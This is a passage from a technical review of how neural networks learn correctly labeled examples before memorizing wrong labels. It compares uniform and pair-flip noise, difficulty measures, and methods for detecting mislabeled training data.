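| Noise rate | $R$ at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best | Final test accuracy | $M$ = 10% | $M$ = 50% | $M$ = 90% |
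|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 85.5% | 11.0 | 18.2 | 44.2 |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 65.9% | 12.0 | 20.1 | 44.5 |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 43.0% | 11.8 | 20.9 | 49.8 |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 20.0% | 10.3 | 23.2 | 71.8 |

At epoch 5, $M$ was at most 3% at each of these rates, while the network assigned 83 to 96% of the mislabeled digits to their true class. At the 80% rate, only one label in five was right, but the true class was still the most common label for every kind of digit, and that was enough for the network to find it in most cases.

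Runs without wrong labels serve as a control. Their test accuracy peaked at 98.6% around epoch 109 and was 98.5% at the end, so training for 200 epochs did almost no harm by itself. In the runs with wrong labels, the final test accuracy was close to the share of correct labels in the training set, or a few points above it.

### From $R$ and $M$ to the training accuracy

At 40% noise, the training accuracy at epoch 5 was 59.1%. This does not mean that the network had learned little, because 40% of the labels are wrong and a network that classified every digit correctly would score only 60%. The observed accuracy can be estimated from $R$ and $M$. If the network ignored the given labels of individual digits, it would be equally accurate on clean and mislabeled ones, so $A$ would equal $R$, or 95.7%. The clean digits would then contribute $0.6 \times 0.957 = 57.4$ points, and the mislabeled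 ones at most $0.4 \times 0.03 = 1.2$ points. The total, 57 to 59%, is within two points of the observed value.

If $M$ is between 0 and 3%, solving $0.6A + 0.4M = 0.591$ gives an $A$ between 96.5 and 98.5%, so the network was one to three points more accurate on clean digits than on mislabeled ones. At 80% noise, the same calculation gives an $A$ of at least 88%, compared with an $R$ of 82.8%. The labels given to individual digits therefore already had a slight effect at epoch 5, well before $M$ reached 10%.

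### How the timing shifts with the noise rate

As the noise rate rose from 20 to 80%, the peak in test accuracy moved from about epoch 6 to epoch 3, while the start of memorization hardly moved. After Baygorrea and Gomes subtracted the chance level, memorization reached 10% between epochs 11 and 12 at all four noise rates. Without that correction, it appeared to start earlier at 80% noise, at epoch 10.3 instead of around 12. The gap between the peak and the start of memorization therefore grew from about five epochs to about nine.

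The later stages of memorization took longer at high noise rates. The network needed 44 epochs to memorize 90% of the wrong labels at 20% noise and 72 epochs at 80% noise. However, it memorized more wrong labels per epoch when there were more of them. Memorizing half of the wrong labels took only about a quarter more epochs at 80% noise (24,000 digits) than at 20% noise (6,000 digits).

Some mislabeled digits passed through another class between their true class and their given label. At 80% noise, around epoch 16, the network gave 36% of the mislabeled digits a class that was neither. This share fell to 3% by the end of training. A curve for $M$ alone would not show this intermediate state, in which the network no longer predicts the true class of many digits but has not yet learned their given labels.

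Baygorrea and Gomes also checked that the network had memorized individual labels rather than learned a general tendency to make errors. They drew new wrong labels for the test images by the same rule and calculated the scaled mutual information between these labels and the predictions, conditional on the true class. At the end of training it was at most 0.03, compared with 0.86 to 0.94 for the training labels.

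### Signs of the order that need no true classes

The study mainly aimed to test a quantity called statistical complexity, which multiplies a measure of how spread out a prediction's probabilities are by a measure of how far they are from uniform. It is zero when the probabilities are uniform and when one class has all the probability. Baygorrea and Gomes wrote down ten hypotheses before the main runs. Five held, four failed, and one could not be tested because no run with wrong labels reached interpolation.

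The average complexity peaked before memorization at 20% and 40% noise, but during memorization at 60% and 80%. Stopping training at that peak therefore lost less than half a point of test accuracy at 20% and 40% noise, but 31 points at 60% and 60 points at 80%.

Two existing rules did much better. One stops when accuracy is highest on 1,000 held-out examples whose labels are as noisy as the training labels, and it lost at most 2 points. The other, Label Wave, counts how many training examples change predicted class from one epoch to the next, and in its best settings it lost about 1 point at most. This count reached a minimum a few epochs into training, close to the peak in test accuracy, and rose again while the network memorized, so a practitioner can see the two stages without knowing any true class.

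### Other data, pair-flip noise and other optimizers

Baygorrea and Gomes planned 280 further runs after seeing the main results, so these runs are exploratory. They repeated the experiment with pair-flip noise and on Fashion-MNIST, which has small pictures of clothing instead of digits. They also replaced Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), added weight decay, and tried a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually. The third column counts only runs with wrong labels. The last column shows how far test accuracy fell from the best epoch to the final one, averaged over the noise rates.

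| Condition | Noise rates | Runs reaching interpolation | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Adam | 20–80% | 0% | 40.3 |
| MNIST, Adam, cosine schedule | 20–80% | 75% | 38.3 |
| MNIST, Adam, weight decay | 20–80% | 3% | 39.5 |
| MNIST, SGD | 20–80% | 100% | 39.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Adam | 20–80% | 0% | 35.7 |
| MNIST, pair-flip, Adam | 10–40% | 3% | 18.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pair-flip, Adam | 20 and 40% | 0% | 20.1 |

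The early peak appeared in every condition. Under uniform noise, it always came earlier at higher noise rates. The losses under pair-flip noise are smaller mainly because the noise rates stop at 40%. Under uniform noise, the main runs lost 12 points at 20% noise and 31 points at 40%.

The optimizer mattered most at the end of training. With SGD, runs with wrong labels reached interpolation at around epoch 113 to 122, compared with epoch 18 for runs without them. With Adam and a constant learning rate, runs at 80% noise did not reach interpolation even after 400 epochs, although $M$ reached 97.5%. On Fashion-MNIST at the same noise rate, $M$ passed 90% in only one of ten runs.

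Pair-flip noise made the onset look much earlier than it was. At a noise rate of 40%, $M$ reached 10% after 1.8 epochs. But after one epoch, when $M$ was 21%, the chance level was already 19%. Corrected for chance, the onset came at 6.9 epochs, and at the lower pair-flip rates it came between 9 and 10, somewhat earlier than under uniform noise. The corrected times for memorizing half of the wrong labels were 17 to 19 epochs, about the same as under uniform noise at similar rates.

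### When every label is wrong

At a noise rate of 100%, every label is a complementary label, meaning it names a class the digit does not belong to. Test accuracy was below the 10% expected from random guessing from the first epoch onward and ended at 0.5%, because the network had learned not to predict each digit's true class. Its predictions on test images contained about 0.13 bits of information about the true class, close to the 0.15 bits that each complementary label provides.

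Baygorrea and Gomes compared this with two ways of assigning labels independently of the image: drawing them from all ten classes and shuffling the existing labels. In both cases, test accuracy was 10.1% and the predictions on test images contained almost no information. The network also memorized fewer of the wrong labels, 86 to 88% after 200 epochs compared with 96%. On Fashion-MNIST, training on labels that were always wrong led to a test accuracy of 1.6%.

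The network first learns whatever the image predicts about the label. At noise rates up to 80%, the most probable label is the true class, so the network appears to ignore the errors. At 100%, the most reliable pattern is that the label is never the true class, so the network learns that instead.

### How well early loss separates the groups

If a network fits clean examples first, mislabeled examples should have a higher loss for a while. Baygorrea and Gomes averaged each example's loss over the first 10, 25 or 50 epochs and calculated the probability that a randomly chosen mislabeled example has a higher average than a randomly chosen clean one. This probability, called AUROC, is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

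The table compares these values with calculated ideal losses. At a noise rate $p$, a network that identifies every true class but has not memorized any individual labels minimizes its expected loss by giving the true class a probability of $1-p$ and each wrong class $p/9$. Its loss is then $-\ln(1-p)$ on clean examples and $-\ln(p/9)$ on mislabeled ones.

| Noise rate | Ideal loss, clean | Ideal loss, mislabeled | AUROC, 10 epochs | AUROC, 25 epochs | AUROC, 50 epochs |
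|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.22 | 3.81 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 40% | 0.51 | 3.11 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 2.71 | 0.997 | 0.980 | 0.934 |
| 80% | 1.61 | 2.42 | 0.977 | 0.846 | 0.722 |

Averaged over the first 10 epochs, the loss separates clean and mislabeled examples almost perfectly up to 60% noise and still very well at 80%. The separation weakens at higher noise rates because the gap between the ideal losses shrinks, from 3.6 at 20% noise to 0.8 at 80%, so ordinary variation between digits can hide more of it. It also weakens when the average covers more epochs, because in the later ones the network has already memorized many wrong labels and their loss has fallen.

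The separation comes from disagreement with the given label, not from uncertainty. Measures of the network's uncertainty, which ignore the given label, reached an AUROC of at most 0.69 over the first 10 epochs. Over 50 epochs, another score that ignores the label, based on how much an example's predicted probabilities vary over time, reached 0.97 at 20% noise. This is presumably because the predictions for mislabeled digits change when the network memorizes their wrong labels, while those for clean digits stay the same.

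### How far the three claims hold

The best-supported finding is that networks fit clean examples before mislabeled ones. In the MNIST runs, the network had fitted almost all the clean digits but almost none of the wrong labels by epoch 5, and it took at least five more epochs to memorize 10% of the wrong labels. The CIFAR-10 curves show the same order in convolutional networks. The MNIST evidence is limited because the digits are easy. Few clean digits are difficult for a network that classifies 98.6% of new digits correctly, so the clean and mislabeled examples are about as distinct as they can be.

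The true-class phase appears on MNIST at every uniform noise rate from 20 to 80%, and in the cats-and-dogs task at 20%. The evidence is thinner for all ten classes of CIFAR-10, where Liu and colleagues report that the network predicted the true class for many mislabeled images but don't say whether it did so for a majority. The phase also depends on the true class being the most probable label for an image, and it is absent when that condition fails, as in the runs with only wrong labels. The claim is therefore that networks first learn the common label for each kind of image, not that they prefer correct labels as such.

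The early peak appears in all of these studies, in both fully connected and convolutional networks. In the MNIST runs, test accuracy peaked five to nine epochs before the corrected memorized fraction reached 10%, while in the runs with cats and dogs it stayed level after $M$ had begun to rise. A fall in test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to when a network starts to memorize. The wrong labels very likely cause the fall, though, since test accuracy did not fall appreciably in the MNIST runs with clean labels. The MNIST peak may have come early partly because the given labels already affected predictions slightly at epoch 5, when the network was more accurate on clean digits than on mislabeled ones.

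## Mislabeled examples compared with difficult correct ones

Few of the clean digits in Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST runs were difficult, but photographs vary more. A correctly labeled photo of a bird in flight against a blue sky can look more like the airplanes in the training set than the other birds. If networks fit such images as late as mislabeled ones, then they fit clean examples first partly because most of those are easier, and a late fit is weak evidence that a label is wrong.

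An example can be difficult for several reasons. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) distinguishes mislabeled examples, outliers and atypical examples. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) divides difficult but correctly labeled examples into rare ones, which have few similar examples in the dataset, and complex ones, whose class is harder to recognize however many there are. Most measures of difficulty give each example a single number, which doesn't show why the example is difficult.

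### Forgetting events

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted how often a network forgets an example it has learned. A forgetting event occurs when the network predicts an example's given label at one check and a different class at the next. They checked each example only when it came up in a training batch, so they missed any changes in between. An example is unforgettable if the network learns it and never forgets it.

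91.7% of the MNIST digits were unforgettable in all five runs. The share fell to 75.3% when every digit's pixels were scrambled in the same way, and to 31.3% on CIFAR-10. Most CIFAR-10 photographs were therefore unstable in at least one run, even though nobody had changed their labels. The most often forgotten photographs tended to show their subject in an unusual way, while the unforgettable ones had obvious features, such as an airplane in a clear sky.

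Toneva and colleagues then changed the labels of 20% of CIFAR-10 at random. No mislabeled image was unforgettable, and the most forgotten images were mislabeled. The network forgot the same images much less often when they had their original labels, so the wrong label itself must make an example harder to fit. The number of times the network forgot an example was only loosely related to when it first learned that example, though, with a rank correlation of 0.56.

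### The depth at which a prediction settles

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured difficulty inside the trained network. They compared an image's internal features at various layers with those of the training images, and took the most common class among the 30 most similar ones as that layer's prediction. The image's prediction depth is the first layer from which all these predictions match the network's final one. If the final prediction is "bird" and the layer predictions, starting from the raw input, are frog, bird, airplane, bird, bird, bird, the depth is 3, counting the input as 0.

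Images with a low prediction depth also tended to be learned earlier in training. To see how an image's label affects its depth, Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on CIFAR-10, holding out a random tenth of the images each time. This gave each image two average depths, one from the networks that trained on it and one from the networks that did not. The table shows the images at the four extreme combinations of these depths.

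| Depth when held out | Depth when trained on | Their description | Typical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Looks like a different class | Mislabeled images, birds against a blue sky |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs, rare kinds of bird |

Mislabeled images and rare birds both have a high depth in training, so the network tends to learn both late. When they are held out, the network settles on a class for a mislabeled image quickly and consistently, while its answer for a rare bird varies between runs. However, a correctly labeled bird against a blue sky falls into the same group as the mislabeled images. Depth can show that a label conflicts with an image's appearance, but only someone who knows the true class can tell whether the label or the appearance is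 misleading.

### The memorization score

Feldman and Zhang measured how far a network's success on an example depends on having trained on it. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), they define the memorization score of example $i$ as

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i) = \tilde y_i \mid i \text{ in training}] - \Pr[h(x_i) = \tilde y_i \mid i \text{ left out}],$$

where $h$ is the trained network and the probabilities are over random starting weights and data order. A score near 0 means that the other examples are enough to predict the given label. A score near 1 means that the network gets the label right only if it has seen it.

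Calculating this exactly would take millions of training runs for 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and for each example compared the networks trained on it with those that were not. In an invented case with ten networks, each image is in the training sets of seven and missing from those of the other three.

| Image | Given label | Correct, of 7 that saw it | Correct, of 3 that did not | Score |
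|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | cat | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Cat half hidden by a blanket | cat | 7 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Typical cat | dog | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| The only hairless cat | cat | 7 | 0 | 1 |

Here "correct" means the network predicts the given label. The mislabeled cat and the hairless cat both score 1, because the other images don't lead the network to predict the given label for either one.

If a second hairless cat is added, and seeing one is enough to recognize the other, both hairless cats' scores fall to 0 under the exact definition, because leaving out one always leaves the other. With random subsets, the other cat is also missing about 30% of the time, so both scores are about 0.3. Adding more typical cats would not lower the mislabeled cat's score, because they would all lead the network to predict "cat".

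Networks fit nearly all their training examples, so the first probability is usually close to 1 and the score depends mostly on the second. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* objects that the score therefore measures generalization. On CIFAR-100, it found no correlation between the score and how well a network could reproduce random labels attached to the same images. The objection matters less for the order of fitting, because the relevant property there is how well the other examples predict a given label.

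Networks tend to learn examples with high scores late, although the score does not itself measure time. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.81 between an example's score and the training step after which a network always classifies it correctly, and a rank correlation of 0.83.

### How many correct examples have high scores

On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images had a score above 0.25. On ImageNet, about 32% scored at least 0.3. When Feldman and Zhang looked at images with high scores, they found a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabeled ones.

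Many of the ImageNet images that scored 0.3 or more must have useful labels, because removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. Removing mostly mislabeled images should have improved the network or at least done little harm. Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs in which one memorized training image strongly affected the result on one test image. On CIFAR-100, removing the training images in these pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%, and almost all of the drop came from the paired test images. Many of the pairs with the strongest effects were near-duplicates, but most of the others showed different photographs of a similar subject.

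*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) ran a more controlled test with handwritten digits. It made one digit rare and trained 100 networks, each on a random 32,000 of the 40,000 examples. Leaving out an example of the rare digit raised the loss on that example by 2.41 on average and by as much as 80.38. The highly memorized digits all appeared exactly once in the training set, like the single hairless cat.

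### Few examples, few labels

Rarity also makes it harder for a network to find the true class of a mislabeled example. Among thousands of ordinary cats, the most common label is almost certain to be right, but a rare kind of cat may have only a few labels, and the most common of those could easily be wrong. With two classes and a 30% chance that any label is wrong, the most common label in a group has a 30% chance of being wrong if the group has one example, 22% if it has three and 10% if it has nine.

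Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, works out what this means for test error. (This is a different Liu from the one behind the 2020 ResNet-34 curves.) In the model, an input that appears $l$ times among $n$ training examples gets $l$ separately drawn labels. If a network memorizes them, the extra test error is at least of the order of

$$\frac{l^2}{n^2} \times \text{(share of the } l \text{ labels that are wrong)},$$

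multiplied by a factor for how common inputs of that frequency are. Wrong labels on frequent inputs therefore do more damage, but they are also easier to correct, because with many labels the majority is probably right. For small $l$, Liu proves that standard corrections have a substantial chance of making the prediction worse. Rare inputs may also have more wrong labels to begin with, since people find them harder to label.

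These results concern error after memorization and don't directly measure timing. They suggest that the true-class phase should be weakest for rare examples, where a network may have no reliable majority to learn from. Liu also plotted the losses of clean and mislabeled CIFAR-10 examples at several stages of training, and the two groups overlapped. The near-perfect separation by early loss that the 2026 study found on MNIST may therefore not hold for photographs.

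### Correct examples that a network learns as late as wrong ones

Maini and colleagues measured the timing directly. They define the learning time of an example as the first epoch after which the network always predicts its given label:

$$t_i = \min\{t^* : \hat y_i(t) = \tilde y_i \text{ for all } t \ge t^*\}.$$

In one experiment, ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, was trained on half of CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images mislabeled. On average it learned clean images first, but many mislabeled and clean images had the same learning time. Learning time separated the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.74, where 0.5 would be guessing.

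Two further experiments isolated the reasons for the overlap. The first combined MNIST and CIFAR-10 into one dataset and mislabeled 10% of each. The network learned the clean digits early, but it learned a large share of the clean CIFAR-10 photographs as slowly as the mislabeled examples. The second used the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, each of which contains five narrower classes, and kept 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images of the five classes, respectively. It varied which images and classes were rare over 20 random splits, so that a class's rarity did not depend on its difficulty. The smaller the class, the later the network learned its images, although no labels had been changed.

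The second design avoids circularity because the size of a group is fixed before training starts. *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding* (2026), by contrast, defines a difficult clean example as one in the top 10, 20 or 30% of its class by learning difficulty, and notes that this score is related to the one under test. Such a definition can show that many of the examples wrongly suspected of being mislabeled are difficult, but it can't show why.

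### From "learned late" to "mislabeled"

The inference from a late fit to a wrong label has three premises:

- A network usually fits clean examples before mislabeled ones.
- It fitted this particular example late.
- It fits few clean examples late.

There is good evidence that networks fit correct labels before wrong ones, and researchers can observe which examples a network fits late. But inferring that those late examples are mislabeled is only justified if the network fits few correctly labeled examples late. This is nearly true of MNIST but false of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where networks learn rare and complex images late even when their labels are correct.

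How reliably a late fit indicates a wrong label depends on the share of labels that are wrong. Suppose a network fits 90% of the mislabeled examples late, along with 10% of the clean ones. If 40% of the labels are wrong, 86% of the late examples are mislabeled. That falls to 50% if 10% of the labels are wrong, and to 16% if 2% are. Experiments with heavy artificial noise therefore make a late fit look like a better sign of a wrong label than it would be in a carefully labeled dataset.

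### Which examples a network forgets in a second round of training

Maini and colleagues found a better way to tell mislabeled examples from difficult correct ones. They trained a network until it fitted half of the data completely, then continued training it on the other half and recorded when it forgot each example from the first. An example's forgetting time is the first epoch of this second round after which the network never again predicts the given label.

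The network forgot mislabeled examples quickly and rare ones slowly, and it did not forget complex ones. If it had learned to label a cat "dog", training on the thousands of correctly labeled cats in the second half moved its prediction back to "cat". The second half contains few examples similar to a rare one, so little pushes against the rare example's label, and its prediction only drifts. Complex examples have many counterparts with the same label, which keep their predictions in place. Maini and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear classifier. With unlimited training, the classifier eventually forgets the rare examples too, and its predictions for them become close to random.

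The table gives the AUROC of each measure for separating mislabeled from clean examples when 10% of the labels are wrong. EMNIST adds handwritten letters to digits, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. All columns except the last come from the first round.

| Dataset | Learning time | Number of epochs correct | Summed confidence in the label | Forgetting events | Second-round forgetting time |
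|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.965 | 0.377 | 0.997 |
| EMNIST | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.386 | 0.987 |
| Imagenette | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.786 | 0.781 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.580 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.300 | 0.865 |

Learning time works well on handwriting and poorly on photographs, as we would expect if photographs include more difficult clean examples. Forgetting time works far better on photographs. But summed confidence does slightly better on CIFAR-10, and the number of correct epochs does slightly better on CIFAR-100, contrary to Maini and colleagues' claim that forgetting time is the best measure on every dataset. The first round therefore contains most of the information, if the measure covers all of training. Learning time depends on a single epoch, so one late mistake on a clean image can change it.

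Values below 0.5 for forgetting events mean that the network forgot mislabeled examples less often than clean ones, which seems to contradict Toneva and colleagues. Maini and colleagues suggest that the network learned the mislabeled examples so late that it had little time left to forget them. Toneva and colleagues, by contrast, ranked examples that the network never learned as the most forgotten.

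Quick forgetting doesn't prove that a label is wrong either. When a network was trained to tell horses from airplanes, the first images it forgot included horses against the sky and airplanes on green backgrounds, all with plausible labels, apparently because it had relied on the background. The results also depend on the learning rate of the second round, since a network taking very small steps can learn the new half of the data without forgetting anything. The method did find real errors in at least one case. When BERT, a language model, was trained on film reviews, the ten sentences that Maini and colleagues list as the earliest forgotten all had the wrong label, including "Lacks depth" marked as positive.

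### Disagreement over the whole course of training

Recent work has also moved from scoring examples at a single moment to tracking them through training, because a mislabeled example and a difficult correct one can get the same score at a given moment. EL2N, a common difficulty score, measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the given label. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 for both a cat mislabeled "dog" and a correctly labeled dog that looks like a cat, both images have a score of $\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.9^2} \approx 1.27$. Their losses are also identical. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) identifies this overlap as the main limitation of EL2N, and *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) describes the same problem for methods that must separate correct from wrong labels among high-loss examples.

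Entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is without using the label, has a similar problem. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compared two photographs of nevi (moles), one mislabeled as melanoma and the other correctly labeled but difficult. Their entropy curves over training were nearly indistinguishable. However, predictions for easy clean images mostly matched the given label throughout training, those for difficult clean images matched it only some of the time, and those for mislabeled images mostly disagreed with it.

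*Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) reports the same pattern for a measure of how often the network's prediction disagrees with the given label. Difficult images lie near the boundary between similar classes, so their predictions flip and they score in the middle. Easy images score low if they are correctly labeled and high if they are mislabeled. The measure still separated the groups after the network had fitted the wrong labels, presumably because it retains the earlier disagreements.

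The pattern is clearest for mislabeled images that would be easy with the right label. Random relabeling produces many of these because it picks images regardless of difficulty. People make more of their labeling errors on ambiguous images, and the network's prediction for a mislabeled image near the decision boundary would flip back and forth, as it does for a difficult image with a correct label.

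## Uniform and class-dependent label noise

Even when uniform noise and pair-flip noise mislabel the same images, a network can fit the wrong labels more easily under one than the other, because uniform noise spreads each class's errors over many classes and pair-flip noise assigns them all to one.

### Counting the labels of 1,000 cats

Suppose a ten-class dataset contains 1,000 cat photographs, and 45% of them are given the label of another class. Both kinds of noise leave 550 cats with the correct label. Uniform noise spreads the other 450 across the nine wrong classes, about 50 each, while pair-flip noise labels all 450 "dog". The correct label is therefore about 11 times as common as any wrong label under uniform noise, but only about 1.2 times as common as "dog" under pair-flip noise.

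The same count shows when the true label loses its lead. At a noise rate $\epsilon$, the true label keeps a share $1-\epsilon$ of the votes. If the wrong labels spread evenly over $s$ classes, each rival gets $\epsilon/s$. The true label leads as long as

$$1-\epsilon > \frac{\epsilon}{s}, \quad\text{or}\quad \epsilon < \frac{s}{s+1}.$$

If label noise spreads a class's wrong labels evenly over other classes, the true label remains the most likely one until the noise rate reaches a threshold, which is 90% for nine other classes and 50% for one. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) derive this threshold in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* and call it the tipping point. With 1,000 classes, it is 99.9% for uniform noise but still 50% for pair-flip noise, because pair-flip noise gives each class only one possible wrong label. *Robust Loss Functions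 under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had already assumed that the true label is more likely than any wrong one, in proving that certain losses tolerate class-dependent noise.

These thresholds refer to the share of labels that end up wrong. If the experimenter draws new labels uniformly from all ten classes, the true label remains the most common as long as fewer than 100% of the examples are selected for relabeling.

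### How much the network has to memorize

A network that treats all cats alike minimizes its loss by assigning each label a probability equal to its frequency among cats. At 45% noise, "cat" gets 0.55, and "dog" gets 0.45 under pair-flip noise or 0.05 under uniform noise. To fit a cat mislabeled "dog", training has to raise the score for "dog" above the score for "cat" on that one image. The gap between the two scores is $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$ under pair-flip noise and $\ln(0.55/0.05) \approx 2.4$ under uniform noise, so pair-flip noise requires a much smaller change specific to that image.

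Uniform noise also leaves more information to store. Under pair-flip noise, the network needs to remember only whether a cat is mislabeled. Under uniform noise, it must also remember which of nine wrong labels the cat has. Baygorrea and Gomes give the uncertainty that remains about a label once the true class is known as $h(\epsilon)$ bits for pair-flip noise and $h(\epsilon) + \epsilon \log_2 9$ bits for uniform noise, where $h(\epsilon)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability $\epsilon$. At 45% noise, this is 1.0 bit per image for pair-flip noise and 2.4 bits for uniform noise.

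The score gap and the amount of information to store both seem to affect when memorization starts. In the MNIST runs at 40% noise, memorization started about five epochs earlier under pair-flip noise than under uniform noise. The score gap alone does not predict the timing. Uniform noise at 80% has a smaller gap than pair-flip noise at 20% (0.8 compared with 1.4), yet memorization started about two epochs later. The network also has far more to store under the 80% uniform noise, 3.3 bits per image compared with 0.7.

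### Do networks learn the most common label first?

The majority label in each class matters only if a network fits it first. Bai and Liu (2021), in *Me-Momentum*, state the usual premise that networks first learn patterns shared by a majority of the training examples, and that they fit clean labels first because those are the majority in each class.

The true label only has to be more common than any single wrong label. It does not have to be the majority, as the MNIST runs at 80% uniform noise showed.

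Bai and Liu count images with the same given label, but a network predicts labels from appearance, so the count among images that look alike should matter more. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 cats and 200 dogs, and 300 of the cats are labeled "dog". Most images labeled "dog" are then cats, but 70% of the cats still have the right label, so a network should learn to call them cats.

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) tested how much the true label's lead over the most common wrong label matters, moving in steps from uniform noise to noise in which the two were equally frequent. The most common wrong label was the class easiest to confuse with the true one in one version, the hardest to confuse in another, and a random class in a third. Performance stayed close to that under uniform noise until the two labels were nearly tied. This is consistent with networks fitting correct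 labels first, although accuracy alone does not show which examples the network fitted first.

The early predictions in the MNIST runs are more direct evidence. Under 40% pair-flip noise, they hardly depended on which digits were mislabeled, as one would expect if the network first learns how often each label occurs among similar images. Networks do not always fit correct labels first, though. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* reports the opposite order in arithmetic tasks.

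### Close to the thresholds

How large a group of similar images must be for its most common label to be reliable depends on the true label's lead. Let $a$ be the true label's expected share and $b$ the share of one rival. In a group of $n$ images, the true label's expected lead over that rival is $n(a-b)$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n\,(a+b-(a-b)^2)}$. The expected lead is at least two standard deviations, which makes a reversal unlikely, once

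$$n \ge \frac{4\,(a+b-(a-b)^2)}{(a-b)^2}.$$

The table gives this group size for ten classes. The numbers for uniform noise are slightly too low because any of the nine wrong classes could outnumber the correct one.

| Noise rate | Lead, uniform (points) | Images needed, uniform | Lead, pair-flip (points) | Images needed, pair-flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 56 | 5 | 20 | 96 |
| 45% | 50 | 6 | 10 | 400 |
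| 49% | 46 | 7 | 2 | 10,000 |
| 80% | 11 | 90 | none | – |
| 89% | 1 | 6,800 | none | – |

Pair-flip noise at 40% obscures the true class about as much as uniform noise at 80% by this measure. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, but may have only a few dozen of a particular kind, such as birds against a blue sky. At 45% pair-flip noise, the most common label in such a small group will often be wrong. The true-class phase should therefore fail for unusual images well before the noise rate reaches 50%.

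Ambiguous images cause a separate problem that more data cannot solve. Suppose a blurry photograph shows a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3. With uniform noise over ten classes, the probability of each label changes from $p$ to

$$q = \left(1 - \tfrac{10}{9}\epsilon\right) p + \frac{\epsilon}{9}.$$

At 45% noise, the formula turns 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.40 and 0.20. It shrinks the differences between classes but keeps their order for any $\epsilon$ below 90%. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) use this in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* to prove that if a network's estimates of the label probabilities become exact as the dataset grows, the network will reach the best possible accuracy at any uniform noise rate below 90%.

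Pair-flip noise can change which label is most likely. If 45% of cats are relabeled "dog" and 45% of dogs are relabeled "deer", a blurry photograph with a 70% chance of showing a cat and a 30% chance of showing a dog gets the label "cat" with probability $0.7 \times 0.55 \approx 0.39$ and "dog" with probability $0.3 \times 0.55 + 0.7 \times 0.45 = 0.48$. For this photograph, "dog" becomes the most likely label when the noise rate exceeds about 36%, so the 50% threshold applies only to images whose true class is certain.

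### Comparisons at equal noise rates

Oyen and colleagues tested the thresholds on artificial data with up to ten classes of points in a plane and 100 training points per class. They trained a network with two hidden layers at noise rates from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and repeated each setting five times. Test accuracy against the true classes stayed high up to the predicted threshold and then fell steeply. When they spread class-dependent errors over one, two or five wrong classes, the noise rate at which accuracy fell depended on the number of wrong classes, not the total number of classes, and was 50% with one wrong class.

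Priebe and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy declined only slowly up to about 90% uniform noise, while the limit for noise that moved labels to the next class was 50%. In the MNIST runs of Baygorrea and Gomes, test accuracy at 80% noise peaked at 86% in epoch 3 and ended at 20%. The final accuracy seems to conflict with the slow decline, but the difference may come from how much each network had memorized. The proof assumes a network that estimates probabilities, and a network that has memorized its labels no longer does.

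Final accuracy does not show whether a network can tell the two groups of examples apart. Several studies examined this, and most found pair-flip or other class-dependent noise harder:

- *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020) sorted examples by high or low loss and high or low uncertainty at 40% noise. Under class-dependent noise, clean and mislabeled examples were spread fairly evenly over the four combinations, and this hardly changed after epoch 10.
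- *Generation and Analysis of Feature-Dependent Pseudo Noise for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2021) plotted the two groups separately. On CIFAR-10 with 20% uniform noise, ResNet-32 quickly fitted the clean examples but very few mislabeled ones. The groups were harder to tell apart under class-dependent noise.
- *Mitigating Memorization in Sample Selection for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) selected probably clean examples from CIFAR-100 at a noise rate of 40%. Under pair-flip noise, only about 70% of the examples chosen by their given labels were clean. Picking at random would have given 60%.

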